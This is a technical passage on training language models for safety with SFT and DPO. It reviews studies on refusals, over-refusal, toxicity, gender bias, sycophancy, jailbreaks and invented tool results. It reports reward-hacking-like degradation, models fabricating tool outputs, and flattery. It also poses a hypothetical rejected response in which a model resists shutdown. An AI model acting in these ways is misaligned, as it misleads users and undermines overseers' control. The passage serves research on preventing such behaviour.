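Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses a different weakness of DPO, which sets no finite target for the margin. IPO's loss is $(\tau m_\theta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, which is lowest at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting similar to beta. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is 5. In the example, log-probabilities of −18 and −15 meet this target, but −30 and −27 do too, so IPO does not prevent both answers' log-probabilities from falling. When Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment with IPO, refusal rates dropped again.

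Newer proposals treat the two answers differently or replace the KL penalty. *ACPO* puts most of the training pressure on the rejected answer and reports that the preferred answer's probability stays roughly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived with other measures of distance between models, chosen so that the loss resists displacement. SafeDPO also changes the loss, by adding safety labels, but its purpose is to prioritize safety, not to stop displacement. The number of proposals suggests that no standard fix has emerged. A steady probability for the preferred answer is also weak evidence of safety on its own. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred answers' probability fell with filtering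 and rose with the SFT term.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the loss or the data causes displacement. *Suan* (2026) calls it a structural artefact of the gradients that DPO and similar methods use. Razin and colleagues emphasise pairs whose answers are too similar. The two accounts are compatible, since the loss allows displacement and the similarity of the answers largely determines whether it happens. For safety training, the data is easier to change, because a developer can discard pairs in which both answers are refusals before training and leave the DPO loss as it is.

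## Why fine-tune first, and does each stage help?

Developers run SFT before DPO for two reasons. First, DPO works best when its reference model tends to write answers like those in the preference pairs, and SFT moves the model towards such answers. Second, DPO changes the relative odds of two answers, which may achieve little if the model almost never writes the one the developer wants. Experiments support starting with SFT, but the case for adding DPO is weaker because it often reduced one kind of error and increased another.

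### What DPO expects of its reference model

Rafailov and colleagues intended both answers in each pair to be samples from the reference model, so that the pairs consist of text the model actually writes. If the model sometimes refuses to plan a burglary and sometimes agrees, the pairs contain both responses, and training can favour one over the other.

Reusing a public dataset is cheaper than collecting new labels, but then the answers come from some other model. If the SFT model that wrote them is not available to serve as the reference model, Rafailov and colleagues fit one to the preferred answers in the dataset:

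$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

When no SFT model is available, the original DPO recipe first trains the reference model to make the preferred answers as likely as possible. This is the same as minimising the SFT loss on them, so the recipe still includes a supervised stage. The stage is meant to reduce distribution shift, the difference between what the reference model tends to write and what the dataset contains. It can only do this roughly, because the unknown source of the preferred answers also wrote the rejected ones, which this stage doesn't train on.

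DPO does not mathematically require fine-tuning first. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and with any given reference model, some language model can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. The loss therefore makes sense for pairs from any source, but the source can matter in practice because datasets are finite. Suppose a large model wrote both answers in every pair, in neat paragraphs, while the small model being trained responds to requests for help with burglary with a rambling list. Training then adjusts the relative odds of two texts that the small model would hardly ever produce, and changes the rambling list only as a side effect.

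### Refusals that the model almost never writes

DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one. If nine people in ten prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the ideal margin is $\ln 9/\beta$, and reaching it multiplies the refusal's odds against the harmful answer by $9^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 3.5 billion with a beta of 0.1, but only 81 with a beta of 0.5. At the higher beta, a burglary plan that started 3,000 times as likely as the refusal would still be about 37 times as likely after perfectly successful training. SFT on refusals improves the starting odds, so a smaller factor is enough to make the refusal more likely than the harmful answer.

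Real training can also improve the odds of a refusal against a compliant reply without making the refusal more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens its reply to a burglary request with "Sure" 40% of the time, with a refusal 0.01% of the time, and otherwise with some other compliant opening. DPO could cut "Sure" to 0.04% and leave the refusal at 0.01%. The odds of the refusal against "Sure" would improve a thousandfold, and the DPO loss on the opening word would fall from 0.69 to 0.41 with a beta of 0.1. But the model would still comply 99.99% of the time, with different first words. The SFT loss on the refusal's opening word would still be 9.2, because it depends only on that word's probability.

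A model like this can't supply its own preferred answers either. If it refuses once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who samples two answers per prompt will find a refusal for about one prompt in 5,000. So the refusals have to come from another source, which brings back the distribution shift.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing to use DPO to make a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. The first used preference pairs from a public corpus, with no answers by the model itself. The third, on a newer version of the model, used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers published by others, along with a second public dataset. Before any safety training, this newer version refused only about 1 to 3% of harmful prompts.

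The second attempt followed the standard recipe more closely. The model generated the pairs, each with a good refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful response as the rejected one. A first round of 24 steps, with beta set to 0.1, had no effect. The researchers then doubled the learning rate and trained for 153 steps at the same beta. Training accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model had shifted toward the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, reached nearly 100%, but the model refused none of the 16 held-out harmful prompts.

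The preferred refusals became more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. Menezes and colleagues report an average reward of +0.85 for them. Under DPO, an answer's reward is beta times the change in its log-probability. With beta at 0.1, the refusals' log-probabilities rose by 8.5 on average, which makes a typical refusal about 5,000 times as likely as before. Refusals would still be rare after this gain if the model's initial chance of refusing was far below 1 in 5,000.

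Menezes and colleagues offer a related explanation. During training, the software scores each token of two fixed texts as if the model had already written the tokens before it. When a user sends a request, the model must choose the first token itself, and that choice largely settles whether it refuses. Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens and the gain of 8.5 is spread evenly over them. Each token gains 0.17, which raises the probability of the first one by less than a fifth. The researchers also blame the small dataset, but the third attempt's failure suggests that size was not the whole problem.

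Safety SFT then worked on the same newer model. The final training set had 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to benign requests and 1,700 general examples. The trained model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful prompts (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An automatic check had counted six answers as failures to refuse, but when the researchers read them, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. The training also lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 27.8% to 22.2%.

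The mix of training data mattered here too. General examples made up only 10.6% of an earlier version's training set, and in a small test that version refused all 16 harmful prompts but also half of the 34 harmless ones. In a later experiment, Menezes and colleagues changed only the share of general data, and over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%.

These failures qualify the advice to fine-tune first. For safety, SFT on refusals has to come first, because these models had already been through SFT on general instructions and still complied with nearly everything. The results do not prove that DPO cannot teach refusals. The first two attempts used an older model, the training runs differed in length and data, and a higher learning rate might have had more effect. The researchers also did not try DPO on the model that safety SFT had produced.

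### Running each stage alone and both together

DPO seems to contribute more on safety problems that are spread through the whole answer than on refusal, which mostly depends on the first few words. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) looked for a lightweight way to correct a model that has already been released. They froze its weights and trained a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that goes before every prompt. In the SFT stage, they trained the prefix to make the model reproduce a safer model's answers. In the DPO stage, the safer model's answer was the preferred one and the original model's answer was the rejected one.

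The comparison of the stages used prompts that language models tend to continue with toxic text. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each continuation. The measure of fluency was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token that another model, Llama-2-7B, assigns to the text. Odd or broken text has high perplexity.

SFT alone produced fluent text that was almost as toxic as before. DPO alone reduced toxicity, but perplexity jumped, a failure that Arif and colleagues compare to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by producing bad output. SFT followed by DPO achieved low toxicity without the jump in perplexity.

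The training record helps explain why SFT left so much toxicity behind. During SFT, the loss fell steadily, but the model's accuracy at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, and rose only once DPO began. Toxic and harmless continuations of the same sentence share much of their vocabulary and style, so learning to imitate the harmless ones probably made both more likely, whereas DPO trains the model on the difference between them.

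The two stages together preserved fluency better in some models than in others. For Llama-2-7B, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 samples fell from 99.2% to 12.5%, while perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 98.3% to 45.8%, while perplexity rose from 8.0 to 14.4. The safer model that Llama-3-8B was imitating did better on both measures, with a share of 35.8% and a perplexity of 9.5.

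A prefix also has very little capacity. It adds about 200,000 parameters to a model of 7 billion, so SFT on all the weights might have removed more of the toxicity on its own. Given how well SFT worked for Menezes and colleagues, this experiment doesn't show that it makes little difference to safety.

In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) ran the same comparison on ordinary fine-tuning, using OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. SFT used only the preferred answers, while DPO used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the share of answers counted as harmless on 50 prompts meant to be harmful, the share counted as helpful on 50 ordinary prompts, and the average of the two.

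| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OPT-350M | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

The combined model did not beat the others on every metric, although Pant's abstract claims it did. SFT alone had the highest share of harmless answers, at 48% compared with 44% for the combined model. With 50 prompts, that is 24 answers compared with 22, a difference too small to show which model is safer. The combined model's lead in helpfulness is a little larger, at 33 answers compared with 28. The average scores behind these percentages also contradict the claim. On the harmful prompts, the combined model averaged −3.68, the worst of the four and slightly worse than the original model's −3.60.

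The test of harmlessness was also weak. Pant chose the 50 prompts at random from those containing "kill", "murder" or "rape", but such a prompt need not ask for anything harmful. A reward model then scored each answer, and answers scoring below −3 counted as harmful. Reward models of this kind score answers on general quality, so an empty or irrelevant reply to a harmful prompt can score low enough to count as harmful. Pant reports that the original model produced a number of such replies, so its 42% is hard to interpret.

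DPO also got less training than SFT, with one pass through the data instead of two. For DPO, Pant used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model trained with DPO alone started from plain OPT-350M, without the initial fine-tuning on preferred answers that Rafailov and colleagues recommend. The combined model had three passes in total, so some of its lead in helpfulness may come from the extra training rather than from DPO itself. Pant also found many pairs in which both answers seemed equally harmful, and such pairs teach the model nothing about safety. The study shows fairly clearly that SFT made this small model much more helpful, but it offers no good evidence that adding DPO made the model safer.

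### What DPO changes after safety fine-tuning

For a developer whose model already refuses, the useful comparison is that model before and after DPO. Zbib and colleagues made this comparison in Arabic, with far larger test sets (1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts). Their DPO data had 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 that ranked a helpful answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal. Each table cell gives the share of harmful prompts the model refused, then the share of harmless prompts it refused. Ideally, DPO would raise the first number and lower the second.

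| Model | Original | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 88.1 / 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 86.1 / 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 89.5 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 96.2 / 31.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7 / 28.8 | 90.0 / 14.0 | 97.2 / 30.1 |

No model got better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones after DPO. ALLaM and the two Qwen models refused fewer prompts of both kinds, while Llama and Fanar refused more of both. ALLaM had the worst trade-off, since its refusal rate fell about four points on harmful prompts and hardly at all on harmless ones. The Fanar result comes from a variant in which the preference pairs for harmless prompts ranked one helpful answer above another. Zbib and colleagues had no comparable measurement for the main version and only estimated its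 figures.

DPO's trade-off may still be worthwhile if it beats a crude alternative that needs no further training, which is to send a random share of prompts to the original model and the rest to the SFT model. For Qwen2.5 3B, sending 64% of prompts to the SFT model would match DPO's over-refusal rate of 17.9% and refuse 85.0% of harmful prompts. DPO refused 86.1%, which is only slightly more. For Qwen2.5 7B, the equivalent mixture would refuse 81.7% of harmful prompts, while DPO refused 89.5%, a real improvement.

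For Llama, a developer could have put more refusals into the SFT data instead of adding DPO. An SFT run with 20% refusals in its data refused 96.2% of harmful prompts, the same share as DPO. It also refused 34.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 31.3% for DPO, so the extra training stage brought only a modest advantage.

The harmless pairs had surprisingly little effect. Zbib and colleagues tested the variant with two helpful answers on all five models. It should have prevented less over-refusal than the main version, which ranks a helpful answer above a refusal. But Qwen2.5 7B refused 14.8% of harmless prompts after the variant and 13.7% after the main version, while Llama refused 28.3% and 31.3%. Perhaps the harmless prompts in the training pairs were not much like the ones the models wrongly refused.

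DPO results were also erratic. In one Llama run with the variant, the model refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, while in a nearly identical run it refused 29.5%. The two runs differed in the order of the data file, but the training software reshuffled the data anyway, so the cause is unknown. Zbib and colleagues repeated their selected SFT runs with three random seeds and found standard deviations of about one point or less, but they did not do the same for the DPO runs. Small changes in the table may therefore be noise, although the Llama and Fanar increases in over-refusal are large.

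Nobody has explained why the same recipe pushed some models towards refusing and others away from it. One possible explanation is that models with similar refusal rates can still differ in ways that change how they respond to DPO. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differed in the data used near the end of pretraining. After SFT, the version that had seen safety data did not refuse significantly more than any of the others. After the same DPO recipe, it refused significantly more than four of the other five. A model's refusal rate after SFT is therefore a poor predictor of how DPO will change that rate.

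Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, report what looks like a clearer success. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data in Hausa, a West African language. The first training set had 3,000 machine-translated examples that people had corrected, and the second added 7,000 uncorrected ones. They tested each model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Gemini as the judge. DPO after SFT greatly reduced over-refusal, and the models still refused every harmful prompt.

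| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness (0 to 1) | Fluency of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| SFT, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

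The original model also refused every harmful prompt, so this test could not show an improvement in safety. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor Hausa, since a model that can barely write the language can't write harmful instructions in it. The judge rated 96.2% of the original model's refusals as low in linguistic quality.

They conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when to refuse. Judging from the table, a simpler explanation may be that DPO mostly undid the SFT. After DPO, both models are close to the original on every measure, including the fluency that SFT had improved. The training prompts all came from harm categories in a safety dataset, so it is hard to see how the pairs could have taught the model to recognise harmless requests. SFT on refusals alone would explain the over-refusal, as it did in the Arabic experiments, and reversing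 that training would explain the recovery.

### When the second stage pays

DPO gets the most useful training pairs when SFT has made refusals common but not yet reliable. If a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability $p$, the chance that two sampled answers include exactly one refusal is $2p(1-p)$. That chance is 50% when the model refuses half the time, 18% when it refuses 90% of the time, and 2% when it refuses 99% of the time. The true figures are lower because a model refuses some prompts nearly always and others hardly ever.

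So a very successful first stage leaves few useful pairs. Most of the others contain two refusals, the kind of pair that caused the damage in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The developer then needs harder prompts, on which the model still makes mistakes. If the model already refuses nearly everything it should and rarely refuses anything else, it may be better to stop after SFT.

DPO also looks more worthwhile when the fault is within the answer, as with toxicity or a refusal that goes on to leak harmful details. In Arif and colleagues' experiments, SFT did little to reduce toxicity, while DPO reduced it a lot. For simple refusals of straightforward requests, a well-mixed SFT dataset accounted for almost all of the improvement in the Brazilian model, and a developer can adjust the mix without running a second algorithm.

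When DPO reduces one kind of error but increases another, its value depends on how often each kind of request arrives. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests for every 100 harmful ones, and the rates Zbib and colleagues measured apply. For Qwen2.5 7B, DPO would prevent about 490 mistaken refusals, but the model would fail to refuse about three more harmful requests. That trade may be good for a homework assistant but bad if the three requests concern explosives. For Llama, DPO would add about 930 mistaken refusals and only three or four correct ones, which few services would want.

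None of these experiments compares DPO after SFT with an equal amount of additional SFT, so it is hard to attribute any gain to DPO itself. They also provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, where the two stages may differ more. A developer can run this comparison with little compute by continuing SFT from the same checkpoint with an adjusted data mix, then testing the resulting model and the DPO model on the same harmful and harmless prompts. The DPO stage is worth keeping if it leads to fewer mistaken refusals while the model refuses harmful requests at the same rate, and if this advantage holds when the random seed changes.

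## Which safety rules can preference pairs express?

Preference pairs can express any safety rule that a developer can illustrate with two answers to the same prompt, one of which follows the rule better. The rule doesn't have to involve refusing a request. Researchers have built pairs to discourage toxic language, gendered assumptions, flattery and invented tool results, with mixed results. Success depends on the rule, who writes the two answers, and which pairs the developer discards before training.

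### Where pairs come from

The oldest way to make preference pairs is to have annotators read two answers to a prompt and mark the better one, as they did for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. These labels reflect human judgement directly, but they are expensive and noisy.

A cheaper method is to have an AI judge label the pairs. The judge is a language model that receives both answers and a written principle, such as "prefer the answer that gives less help with a crime", and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, but used the judge's choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning rather than for DPO. A developer can change the rule by rewriting the principle and having the judge label the answers again. Anything the judge consistently overlooks can affect labels throughout the dataset.

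Developers can avoid labelling preference pairs by taking the two answers in each pair from models of known quality. Arif and colleagues took one from a safer model and the other from the model they wanted to fix. This method requires a safer model that has already been trained. For Llama-2-7B, they used one that other researchers had trained with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. Arif and colleagues then needed only 1,079 examples to train their prefix.

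The safer model that supplies the preferred answers can come from a different family than the model being patched. The patched Llama-2 gave at least one toxic continuation to 18.3% of prompts when the preferred answers came from a safer Llama-2, 8.3% when they came from a safer Aya-23, a multilingual model, and 5.0% when they came from a safer Llama-3. The exact ranking may not mean much, because the figure with the safer Llama-2 was 12.5% in the main experiment, but the outside models clearly did no worse.

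One model can also supply both answers if the developer changes the prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked a model a plain question and then the same question with a misleading cue. They used the answer to the plain question as the preferred answer to the altered one. This method can only extend good behaviour that the model already shows.

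### Whose words to train on

The argument for using on-policy data, which the model being trained generates itself, is strongest for the preferred answer, because DPO is meant to make that answer more likely.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of refusals for a small Chinese and English chat model from the video platform Bilibili. People wrote one set of refusals, and the SFT model generated the other with a system prompt telling it to refuse. In both cases, the rejected answer was the SFT model's normal response.

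Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for help in creating a computer virus. The human-written refusal apologises, declines to answer "for now" and invites another question. The model's own refusal explains that viruses damage systems and steal information, then suggests ways to protect a computer. They report that the human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, and that training on them raised the refusal rate too far and made the model forget other skills. Training on the model's own refusals did not have these side effects.

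The report gives no refusal rates for either version, so the size of the difference is unknown. The two refusals also differ in content, since the human-written one would fit any prompt and the model's own is about viruses. A model that learns a refusal that fits any prompt could easily start using it everywhere, regardless of who wrote it.

Irpan and colleagues tested more directly, using SFT, how much it matters which model writes the training answers. When they trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist flattery with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, it scored 89.1%. They also trained it to refuse disguised harmful requests. With answers from its immediate predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave harmful answers to 11.2% of these requests, compared with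 2.9% when trained on its own answers, but it answered 87.5% of harmless requests that looked similar, rather than 73.1%. So answers from a far weaker model seem to damage the model being trained, but answers from a close relative may be acceptable.

### Two filters

Automatically generated pairs include many bad ones. Arif and colleagues removed them with two tests, both based on a score $S$ for which higher means more harmful:

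$$|S(y_l) - S(y_w)| > \tau_{\text{margin}}, \qquad S(y_w) < \tau_{\text{winner}}$$

The first test requires a minimum safety gap between the rejected answer $y_l$ and the preferred answer $y_w$. The second requires the preferred answer itself to be acceptable. For toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, the thresholds were 0.3 for the gap and 0.5 for the preferred answer. The scores below are invented to illustrate the tests.

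| Rejected answer's toxicity | Preferred answer's toxicity | Gap above 0.3? | Preferred answer acceptable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | No | Yes | Dropped |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes | No | Dropped |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes | Kept, though the order is wrong |

The gap filter removes pairs like the one in the second row, where the ranking may reflect noise in the scorer or a difference in style. In refusal training, such a filter also removes pairs of two refusals, which were so damaging in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The acceptability filter removes pairs like the one in the third row. Without it, DPO would train the model to prefer an abusive answer over a more abusive one.

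The last row shows that a pair with its labels reversed can pass both tests, because the formula uses the absolute difference. Arif and colleagues made this unlikely by choosing the least toxic of 25 answers from the safer model as the preferred one. Removing the absolute value would rule it out.

For refusals, they replaced the scores with verdicts from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. They kept a pair only if the classifier called the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe, so this one check replaced both filters. Such strict filtering likely has a drawback, because it discards the close calls and leaves few training examples near the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

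### One pair for each rule

The table gives an example for each main rule researchers have tried to teach. The answers are shortened, and some are invented.

| Rule | Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | How do I hack a company and steal its designs? | Declines and explains that this is illegal | Lists ways to trick employees |
| Answer a harmless request that looks harmful | Where can I shoot a photo? | Suggests some places | Declines to discuss shooting |
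| Give the safe part of an answer | How much energy does it take to ignite a firework? | Explains the principle and refers to the maker's instructions | Gives exact figures and a wiring plan |
| Avoid toxic text | My neighbour blocked my drive again, and | Continues with a complaint | Continues with abuse |
| Avoid assumptions about gender | My friend likes gray color, and | Continues with "they" | Continues with "he" |
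| Do not flatter the user | I think 2 + 2 is 5. Is it 4 or 5? | 4 | 5 |
| Admit that a tool is missing | Look up this restaurant's address with the address tool (no tool supplied) | Says that it has no such tool | Invents an address |

### Refusing and answering

Plain refusal is the easiest of these rules to write as preference pairs. Arif and colleagues first fine-tuned three models to be compliant, and the models then gave harmful answers to 68 to 70% of 320 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. After SFT and DPO on the prefix, the rate was 0% for all three.

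These zeros need confirmation. The patched model and the safer model have the same perplexity to four decimal places in all three cases. That would be very surprising unless the two wrote the same text, and it could be a reporting error. The paper's separate experiment on initialisation implies a rate of about 2% for one of the models. The evaluation measured only harmful answers and fluency, so it does not show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

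To teach a model to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a developer reverses the ranking and prefers a helpful answer to a refusal. These pairs don't always prevent over-refusal, which still rose in some of Zbib and colleagues' models. A separate problem arises when one answer is more helpful but less safe than the other, because the developer must then choose between helpfulness and safety with a single label.

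### Giving the safe part of an answer

Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. OpenAI's web article *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how earlier ChatGPT models learned to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The paper argues that this approach fails when the intent is unclear, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where a high-level answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker.

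OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, bases safety training on the model's output instead of the user's intent. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and compared one version, gpt-5-thinking, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that, in that comparison and in controlled experiments, safe completion improved safety, particularly on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the model much more helpful.

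OpenAI trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, so its results do not show that DPO would achieve the same. A developer could write the rule as two pairs, with the partial answer preferred to the full one in one pair and to a refusal in the other. But there are usually many possible partial answers, ranging from a vague sentence to nearly complete instructions. Reinforcement learning can score each one, whereas pairs rank only the answers they include, so a developer would need many pairs to mark where helpful detail becomes dangerous.

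### Toxic and biased text

Training on preference pairs achieved results on toxicity that SFT alone could not in Arif and colleagues' experiments. Their work on gender bias shows how a model can satisfy a rule without learning what the developer intended.

They scored each answer for bias by averaging two measures. One was whether the text contained any gendered word, such as "she" or "his". The other was the difference between the probabilities the model gave to male and female words. They kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Training cut the share of sentences with gendered words from about 30% to 1% or less in all three models. The difference in probabilities fell from 0.64 to 0.26 in Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, but only from 0.45 to 0.43 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

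Two sample outputs suggest that Vicuna-7B got its near-perfect result by writing generic descriptions. One prompt began with a friend who likes the colour gray, and the other with a friend who likes collecting. The trained model continued both with the same description of a sociable, outgoing person who is eager to learn, which contains no gendered words and has nothing to do with gray or collecting. The measure counts every gendered word as bias, including "she" for somebody's sister, so a model can score well by leaving out specific details about people.

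Separately trained rules did not combine easily either. Llama-2-7B gave a toxic continuation to 100% of test prompts with no prefix, and to 43% with a prefix trained only against toxicity. When Arif and colleagues averaged that prefix with the one for gender bias, the rate returned to 100%. The gender bias prefix alone appeared to eliminate toxicity, but the text was so repetitive that the researchers did not count this as a success.

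### Flattery and disguised requests

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who never says no. Irpan and colleagues treat both as the same kind of failure, in which a cue that should be irrelevant changes the answer.

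The flattery examples were multiple-choice questions with an added statement that the user preferred a wrong option. The jailbreak examples disguised harmful requests in several ways and included only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

They compared three main ways of using this material. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is SFT on the altered prompt, with the model's answer to the plain prompt as the target. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one, without using the answers. DPO uses the same preferred answers as BCT and adds the model's answer to the altered prompt as the rejected one. Comparing BCT with DPO therefore comes close to showing what the rejected answer contributes.

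Each cell gives the result before training, after BCT and after DPO. For the first and last columns, higher is better.

| Model | Wrong suggestion resisted | Harmful response rate, disguised requests | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.7 / 72.0% | 54.4 / 2.1 / 2.2% | 95.2 / 92.2 / 88.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 80.0 / 71.9% | 71.3 / 3.5 / 1.8% | 93.3 / 90.5 / 88.5% |
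| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 74.0 / 66.1% | 88.8 / 33.7 / 20.8% | 98.1 / 92.4 / 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 79.5 / 72.5% | 76.4 / 11.0 / 5.6% | 97.1 / 89.4 / 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 89.2 / 73.0% | 67.8 / 2.9 / 3.5% | 98.1 / 73.1 / 63.8% |

DPO was the best method against flattery only for the smallest model. It did worse than BCT on the other four, and it left Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion than before training. The model had not lost its knowledge, since its accuracy on the unaltered questions barely changed.

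The difference between the two datasets may explain this. Every jailbreak pair had one refusal and one compliant answer, but the two answers in a flattery pair don't seem to have been required to differ. Gemini already resisted 86% of wrong suggestions, so most of its flattery pairs would then have contained two correct answers in slightly different words. Similar answers also caused likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Gemini results, but filtering the pairs would be an easy way to do so.

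Training on rejected answers helped more with disguised requests. DPO produced clearly fewer harmful answers than BCT in three models and about as many in the other two. It also answered fewer harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones in all five models, although that test had only 105 prompts and some of the differences are small. The preference pairs included no harmless prompts, and Irpan and colleagues expect adding some to reduce over-refusal.

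ACT made models resist flattery about as well as BCT did. It was much less effective against jailbreaks, leaving Gemini's harmful response rate at 52.2%, but Gemini still answered 95.2% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### Admitting that a tool is missing

A model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, sometimes responds as if it were using one that it does not have. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with 296 tools and requests that no model could answer without them. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

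One study applied DPO to ReCall-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason about tools and call them. That training had made it much better at tasks with tools but also much more likely to invent tools. In preference pairs where the tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this and the rejected one invented a result. Other pairs, where the tool was available, favored a correct call over a needless refusal and were meant to keep the model from becoming passive.

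| Model | Invented results, no tool supplied | Invented results, irrelevant tool supplied | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced invented results far more than the written instruction did, but the model still invented them more often than it had before reinforcement learning. It also lost about half of the skill it had gained from reinforcement learning, despite the mirror-image pairs. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing invention unavoidably makes a model less useful, but this experiment can't support that conclusion because they tried only one set of pairs on one model. A different balance between the two kinds of pairs might have done better.

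### Accepting correction or shutdown

A developer could also write pairs about how a model responds to being stopped. Suppose an operator interrupts a task and tells the model to hand over its work. In the preferred response, the model stops and reports what is unfinished, while in the rejected one it argues or finishes the task anyway.

There is little evidence that DPO on such pairs works. None of the experiments by Arif, Irpan or Yin and their colleagues tested it, and a convincing test would be hard to design. Pairs of short written answers only train the model to say it will stop, which is different from stopping when it has the tools to continue. The rule could also interfere with training against flattery, because it requires the model to yield when a person objects, while training against flattery teaches it to hold its position. The pairs would have to teach it to distinguish an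 instruction about its behavior from a mistaken claim about a fact.

### Recipes in practice

Developers of released models usually mix safety pairs with pairs for other purposes. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary. They ran SFT on fewer than 100,000 examples, then one pass of DPO on more than 100,000 pairs, with beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the SFT rate.

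The pairs covered writing, instruction following and safety. For writing, a reward model scored several answers from the model. For instruction following, people built and labelled the pairs, with rules such as a length limit. For safety, the team used the self-generated refusals. The report does not break the total down by purpose.

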